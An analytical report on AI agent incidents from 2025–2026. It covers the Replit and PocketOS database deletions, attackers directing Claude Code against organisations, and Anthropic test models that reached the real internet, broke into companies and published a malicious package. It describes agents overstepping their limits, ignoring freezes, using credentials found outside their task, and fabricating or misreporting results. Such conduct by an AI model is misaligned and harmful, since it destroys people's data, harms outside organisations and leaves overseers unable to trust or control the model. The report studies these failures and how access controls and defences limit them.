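Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. On 11 July 2025 he began a public trial of Replit, where users describe an app in plain language and an agent builds it. He hoped to have a working app within 30 days. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. By the fourth day it was overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs. It also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database.

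Lemkin tried to stop this with instructions. He declared a freeze on changes, and Tom's Hardware reports that one of his directives read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent told him it had run `npm run db:push` without asking, according to LatestLY. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match an app's code, and developers routinely run such commands on test databases. But at the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr admits it had never occurred to its team that the two were the same.

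The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which could explain the error without any attempt to deceive.

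Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Within days the company began giving each app separate test and live databases, a feature that was in beta by 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's current documentation states that the agent can't modify the live database and generally reads its data from a read-only copy.

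The agent can still cause data loss indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning. Some older apps also shared a database with the app they were copied from until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

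### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

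The agent lacked a credential for that, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. It also let anyone who had it delete live data, which Crane says he didn't know.

The agent sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

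The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the customer got everything back. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but copies still existed.

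Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that they couldn't, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest scope available. But he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Even on Railway's account, then, a customer could create a token with full access for a minor task without noticing.

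### Two kinds of grant

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access the agent used | The app's only database | A token with powers over the whole Railway account |
| Who gave the access | Replit, by designing its platform that way | Nobody deliberately: Crane made the token for another job, Railway gave it wide powers, and it was in a file the agent could read |
| What was supposed to prevent the deletion | Lemkin's freeze | General rules against destructive actions |
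| Did the agent keep to its access? | Yes, but it broke its instructions | No, it used a key meant for something else |

Lemkin could see that the agent was working on his database and had told it to stop, but he wrongly assumed that this instruction would be enough and that his live data was somewhere else. Crane didn't know the agent had the power to delete live data, so he couldn't have withdrawn it.

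Because the token was valid, Railway treated the request like one from a customer's automated script. Railway had also built an MCP server that let users choose which projects an agent could reach, but the agent didn't need it because it could contact Railway directly with a shell and a token.

### Written rules and technical limits

Cursor's general instructions and PocketOS's project rules both warned the agent against destructive actions. Crane concluded that such text is "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits. SaaStr came to a similar view after finding that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

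A model may also lose an instruction altogether. In another case, the personal agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she attributed this to the agent dropping her instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Summarising the history would not have removed a lock on the delete function.

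In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested written rules by rebuilding 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and running agents based on five current models in them. Restating a rule left most of the harm in place. A warning after each tool result that named the particular danger and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, and harm fell to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the danger left harm at 83% to 98%.

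A written warning can therefore help a great deal if it includes something the agent has missed, such as the fact that the tests will erase live data. But whoever writes it has to know about the danger beforehand. Lemkin didn't know that he had only one database, and Crane didn't know what his token could do. Anyone who had known would probably have removed the agent's access instead of writing a warning.

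Technical limits can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent to planning. The developer can find and fix a bug of this kind, unlike a model's tendency to sometimes ignore instructions.

### Why the confessions explain little

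Both agents described the deletions in the language of guilt. Replit's agent said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Cursor's agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented that statement as the agent "on the record", and news reports widely repeated what both agents had written.

When a user asks a language model "why did you do that?", the model generates new text from the conversation so far, which by then includes the commands, the rules and the user's complaint. It doesn't retrieve a stored motive. The answer may be correct, especially if the model wrote down its reasoning before it acted, but it can also be a plausible story that has little to do with what led to the action.

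Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. It answered yes and repeated his description almost word for word. That answer was predictable from the question, whatever had caused the deletion.

The Cursor agent also overstated its fault when it said it had violated everything. The only safety rule it quotes in full prohibits destructive commands in git, the tool developers use to manage versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is far worse, but it isn't a git command. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that nobody had written a rule for this situation, which is more useful to know than the agent's claim.

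Agents can also report damage they haven't done. In May 2026, a Railway customer posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) after Railway's assistant told him that it had erased a volume and that he might want to find a backup. Railway's support bot pointed out that his screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so they had never taken effect.

People can still check claims in the confessions against logs, which can show which command ran and when, and against the instructions, which show which rules applied. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to compare an agent's claims with the actual state of its workspace. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database instead of relying on them.

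### Rebuilding the accident

Changing one suspected cause and rerunning the task is a better way to find out why an agent failed. Wang and colleagues did this for the Replit case. They built a project under a code freeze and asked agents to fix a bug. The project's tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in an otherwise identical version. The agents deleted live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 sessions where they used the temporary one.

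In the rebuild, sharing a database was enough to make an ordinary test run destroy data. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Lemkin. He never published his full prompts, and the original agent used older models and reported running a different command. But the result fits Replit's decision to separate the databases, and it could explain the deletion without assuming that the agent panicked.

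Across all the rebuilt incidents, agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those, the agent generally did what its task called for but missed an ordinary hazard.

### Careless access or an agent that goes looking

These findings support the view that both deletions were ordinary failures of access management. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) blames PocketOS's loss on human design choices, such as excessive privileges and fragile backups, rather than rogue behaviour by the AI. George Gerchow, a security expert quoted there, was most alarmed that the agent had credentials authorising the deletion and that the same interface controlled the backups.

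A person had apparently made a very similar mistake eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one with the live data, using the same kind of request as Cursor's agent. Coding agents also make technical mistakes that a badly written script might make. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that one deleted the files in September 2026 because it mishandled junctions, which are links between folders in Windows.

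On the other explanation, the important fact is that the agent looked for a way round an obstacle. A script would have stopped with an error when it met the mismatched credential. An employee would probably have asked a colleague, and would at least have known that a token in an unrelated file was for something else. Abdelwahab, whose company had reasons to emphasise the agent's part, argues that what agents do is less closely tied to their task. He says a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

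Anthropic's incident log describes an agent searching for tokens, much as Cursor's agent did. Wang and colleagues also recreated an incident in which an agent had entered a restricted part of a government health portal. The five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter that part in 14 of 15 sessions.

The first explanation fits Replit better, because the agent used a database it worked with every day. Still, an employee warned eleven times would probably have left the database alone. Both explanations are needed for PocketOS. The agent's search would have been harmless if the token had been limited to web addresses, and the agent would not have used the token if it had stopped to ask.

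The agent's persistence also makes careless access more dangerous than it used to be. A token with excessive permissions can sit in a file for years without harm because employees have no reason to try it. But an agent that treats every credential it finds as a possible way to finish its task may use that token on its first day.

### What limited the damage

Neither firm lost its data for good, mainly because copies survived. Lemkin could recover his, although the agent had told him otherwise. PocketOS first used its old backup and other companies' records, then depended on Railway. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had still given no clear answer about recovery. Crane had publicized the deletion on X and reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A customer with less publicity might have waited longer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the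 customer who had deleted the wrong volume that such a deletion was immediate and permanent.

The small scale also limited the harm. The Stack considered "production" a rather grand word for what it called Lemkin's pet project. PocketOS had paying customers, but they were small firms that could get through a Saturday with emails and payment records. A hospital or a bank would have found that much harder.

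Limits on access did little to reduce the harm. PocketOS's token covered the whole Railway account, so the agent could have deleted more than it did. It deleted only one volume because that was all it was trying to delete. Some of Railway's copies evidently survived the request, which was the closest thing to a working limit. A customer's token couldn't delete those copies, or at least this request didn't.

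Replit's main fix was an actual limit on access. Railway instead made deletion reversible by delaying requests like the agent's for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website. The delay also protects against human mistakes, provided someone notices in time, but it wouldn't help if an agent leaked the data. Railway also promised to make the choice of token scope clearer.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

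### How often this happens

Several groups have counted accidents like these. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022. In 92 of them the system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the company Cyera searched more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and confirmed 188 cases in which AI systems harmed an organisation without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from attention to the problem.

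Two other counts show the kinds of damage coding agents do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers 547 incidents, of which 31.1% involved data loss and nearly 60% were in the two highest severity levels. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 207 incidents and exploits. Agents deleted files in 39% of these cases, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

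None of these counts gives a rate per hour of use, because none includes the total time agents worked. Cyera's 188 cases would be alarming over a million hours of agent work but reassuring over ten billion. Kumar and colleagues warn against estimating failure rates from their registry. The high share of severe cases in the other collections may also reflect which accidents people report more than how accidents usually end.

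Some reports wrongly blame agents. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. They found that two records contradicted their sources. One was the story that an agent had erased a finished season of a Swedish television show, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

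Incident counts rarely include harmless deletions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents could run commands without approval and reach live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems while fixing bugs. Both tables were temporary, and a developer had just created them and planned to rebuild them, so the company recorded no security incident. The company's controls would not have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

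## Hackers who directed coding agents in 2025

Lemkin and Crane wanted useful work from their agents, and either would have cut off his agent's access if he had seen the danger. But human control over an agent's access doesn't protect others when the person in control intends harm, as the people who set up the agents did in two operations that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

### One operator and at least 17 organisations

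In the first case, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. Anthropic estimates that the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware does. Ransom demands were usually $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

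Because Claude Code has a shell, it could run security-testing software itself instead of telling the operator what to type. The operator had written down some preferred methods, but Claude made many of the decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. It also decided how much money to demand, based on the victims' financial records.

Anthropic's mock-up of one session summary includes a note that the operator had disabled approval prompts. These prompts protect the person running the agent, so leaving them on would have done little to protect the 17 organisations.

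### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation in mid-September 2025 and made it public on 13 November. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

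The attackers had built a system that divided the work among several instances of Claude Code and pursued several targets at once. MCP servers connected Claude to a browser and to machines that could run commands and security-testing programs. Most of those programs were open source, and anybody can download them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then, according to Anthropic's shorter summary, stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final selection of data to take.

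In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. People contributed about 3% to 5% of the combined time in these examples.

The 80% to 90% figure is inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It measures the amount of work, not its importance. Entering a government agency's name as a target takes a few seconds, but for that agency it is the most important decision.

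### Who gave the access

The attackers deliberately gave their agents computers, software and instructions for a specific task. Their care in doing so made the agents more effective at breaking in, although access granted deliberately is usually the most reassuring kind.

Anthropic had also granted access by letting the attackers use Claude, without knowing their purpose. The victims had not granted the attackers any access, but their systems accepted the stolen credentials because they were valid, as PocketOS's token was.

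Keeping agents to their instructions is usually a safety goal, but here the instructions were harmful, so an agent that refused them would have helped. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but that training did not stop either operation. Refusal is a propensity, like Operator's tendency to ask before a purchase, and an attacker can keep testing it until it fails.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

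Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the November report for containing no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers the attackers used, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders couldn't tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. Beaumont also considered the techniques off-the-shelf and said that the report gave outsiders little means of checking it.

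The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further, accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

The complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, which may have helped them but doesn't let anyone else check the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic also made a large error in its summary, where it first reported thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

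Anthropic had already conceded much of Beaumont's point about novelty, since its report describes the attackers' tools as overwhelmingly standard. It claimed that the new element was how much of the work the model did with those tools. An intrusion that uses familiar steps can still be new if it needs only a few minutes of a person's attention.

LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motive. Anthropic does compete with open models, so readers have reason to be careful with its claims, but this doesn't disprove the attack. Anthropic has since shared more technical evidence, and its September 2026 threat report includes indicators of compromise for several cases.

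### Similar attacks in 2026

That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One French-speaking activist, working alone, tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so this success rate is probably not typical.

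Attackers also no longer have to build their own system. ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program released in July 2026, plans and carries out intrusions using whichever language model the user connects. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that a China-based group used it against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them. Other attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

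Governments have also confirmed such attacks. In November 2026, Switzerland reported its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, and two were against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it didn't give a count or separate attempts from break-ins.

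Given this evidence, the general claim that agents can do much of the work of an intrusion is hard to dismiss as one company's marketing, but the evidence doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures for 2025.

### What still limited the attackers

Several things held the attackers back in 2025, some of which depend on the quality of the model and others on who runs it. An open-weight model is one its developer has published for anyone to download and run.

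| Limit in 2025 | If models get better | If attackers run an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model invented results | Weakens | Depends on how good that model is |
| People had to make decisions | Weakens | Depends on how good that model is |
| The provider could close accounts | Remains, if the provider detects the misuse | Disappears |
| Victims controlled access to their own systems | Remains, but attackers find mistakes faster | Remains |

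In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it believes was the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish without a person involved (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google had not yet seen such an attack at the time of an earlier report, covered in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

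Models still produce many attacks that don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. But failed attempts take an attacker very little effort when nobody has to check them, so an unreliable system can still break into some of its targets.

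The attackers themselves made the decisions that required a human, and they had every reason to approve. The need for human decisions protected victims only indirectly, because the attackers' limited time restricted how many targets they could handle at once.

In most of the operations Anthropic described in 2026, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step. Removing people may therefore increase the number of attacks more than the damage each one does.

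### Closing the accounts

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It had also banned the accounts behind the extortion operation and begun building a new classifier to detect similar activity. The bans are the best support in these cases for the view that human-granted access still limits harm, because someone other than the attacker controlled the agent's access and withdrew it.

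The bans came after the attackers had got into several organisations, and they couldn't recover stolen data. They also work only until the attackers find another way to get access. The activist who targeted European politics ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, credentials that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. In another case, criminals took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The requests appear to the provider to come from a paying customer, and if it cancels the key, the attacker can switch to another stolen one.

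When an attacker runs an open-weight model, no provider can notice the attack or close the attacker's account. Anthropic discovered the 2025 operations because they ran on its own service. Vehent (2026) argues in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that such attacks have already happened, because the ARTEX campaigns relied on mid-tier open-weight models.

The best open-weight models are not far behind on this kind of work. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on building complete attacks that exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public five months earlier because it judged the model too dangerous. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports these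 results and puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

LeCun's suspicion about Anthropic's motives also applies to this test, because the test makes a competitor's open model look dangerous. But outsiders can examine GLM-5.3 themselves, which they could not do with the 2025 campaign.

Withdrawing attack software also does little to stop its use once people have copies. ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. A search of data up to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to security researchers and testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

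### Access controls at the target

Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of the roughly 30 organisations targeted in the 2025 campaign, and it doesn't explain what stopped the attackers at the others. Attackers with better tools have also failed often. Microsoft found that a Chinese government-aligned group using the AI agent ARTEX failed against most of its targets in autumn 2026. However, the same group gained lasting privileged access to the cloud systems of many organisations, in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

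The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report mostly used stolen credentials and known flaws that the victims hadn't fixed. None of their operations depended on an entirely new technique. One hacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours.

An intruder can exploit an overly broad token just as PocketOS's own agent did. Limiting the token's permissions protects a company from both its own agent and an intruder's, whichever model the intruder uses. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens with narrow, task-specific permissions. (The title follows an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence".)

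The FBI also advises organisations to revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, then have staff review the case. A security team that needs half a day to respond is too slow for an intrusion that takes three hours. But when the system cuts off a legitimate user by mistake, it causes the disruption that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

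## Test models that reached the real internet in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of four organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had directed the models at those organisations, and nobody at Anthropic knew the models could reach them. The company had told each model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open.

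### A closed exercise with an open connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic uses to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret information, the "flag". The security company Irregular built these exercises.

The models should have been able to attack only made-up targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection, which neither company noticed, to a misunderstanding between the two. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but didn't limit where they could look for the flag. It had also left off the safeguards against hacking that it adds to its public models, to measure what the models could do without them.

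The closed environment was therefore almost the only thing keeping the models away from outsiders. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person took part after it started.

### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic described three incidents on 30 July and added a fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each case, the model had unintended access to the open internet.

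| Model | What the exercise asked for | What happened first | Harm to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieve a flag from a target machine | The model accidentally made the target unreachable | It took over a third party's machine, collected more credentials, weakened the security settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat app | It failed to find the name, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name | It took credentials and user records from the company's live system, and in at least one run deleted a user's account |
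| An internal research model | Attack a set of assigned targets | The environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours | It entered one company's system, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hack a fictional company | It decided to go through the Python package registry PyPI | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered one security company's live database |

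In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to complete the exercise as intended. PocketOS's agent had also met an obstacle before it looked for a credential. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop by using a command for abandoning the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

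Only the internal research model stopped its attack because it recognised that the company was real. Opus 4.7 stopped when the company's system no longer responded. The early version of Opus 4.6 reached its token limit, and Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing a second malicious package.

### From one connection to a live database

An internet connection alone lets a model do what anyone can do online, such as read web pages and sign up for services. The models needed much more than that to enter private systems, and they obtained it as they worked.

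Mythos 5 went furthest. It got past the registry's sign-up requirements and published its package. One of the systems that installed the package belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's database. Anthropic and Irregular had not meant to allow even the first of these steps. The security company had never dealt with the model, which had no information about the company when it published the package.

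The early Opus 4.6 also found a password in a file on the machine it had entered and used it to get more credentials. Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities fits this well, because what the models could obtain through the first connection mattered more than what it allowed directly.

Most of the later steps depended on weaknesses in the affected organisations' security. In the three incidents it reported in July, Anthropic found that the models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. Better security could therefore have stopped much of this, but the organisations had no reason to expect an attack from a safety test.

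PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. If the package had stayed up longer, or if ordinary developers had installed it, the model might have collected credentials from people with far less protection.

### How the incidents came to light

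On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day.

That first search covered 141,006 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in each run. Anthropic had selected the runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but had missed some. It noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing runs included the early Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

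Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

The first search found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often a model will attack outsiders when it has the chance, because many of the models may have had no working internet connection or may have solved the exercise without looking for one.

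The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the connection might have stayed open longer, and nobody affected would have known whom to ask about it.

### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning a fault in the models' own behavior. The models had read that they were in a simulation and had apparently believed it. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

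Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so for only 1% during the original run.

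To test for recklessness, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

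Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as a permitted target, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company's website, Opus 4.7 acted against the site in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited it.

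The replays also undermined the most encouraging finding in the July report, that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original result may have been chance. But when Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it stopped in every replay shortly after its target had gone down.

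Clear instructions would evidently have prevented some of the harm, but their effect can fade. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was its most recent input, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it now calls one decision a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one had practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it more usable and early evidence suggested that the practice made the model lazy. Later experiments indicated that such practice reduces biased reasoning and doesn't cause much laziness.

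Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. This counts against the idea that the models were plotting, but the organisations they entered were still harmed when a model that was only trying to finish an exercise deleted an account and took people's data.

Anthropic investigated its own models and has reasons to prefer a mild explanation, although its second report was harsher than its first. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that such close access also raises questions about METR's independence. METR had published no findings on the four incidents by early December. Its separate October review,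 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on Anthropic's own August risk report.

### Repeating the situation on purpose

Seven runs are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation. The model got a capture-the-flag task, set in a realistic but fake internet, that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to exceed a sandbox's limits during ordinary coding work.

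| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to cross the sandbox's limits in coding work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises. But in the hacking task they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real organisations. The improvement was much clearer in the coding results.

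These percentages probably overstate how often the models would do harm in normal use. Another model ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and ordinary users rarely ask for a cyberattack or set a task with no permitted solution. In this test, the newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

That last caveat makes the results hard to interpret. A model that attacks only when it correctly detects a simulation would be harmless on the real internet. But during its real attack, Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation. The test can't show whether the newer models would make the same mistake.

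### When the internet access is deliberate

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. Liu and Gold reported in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August.

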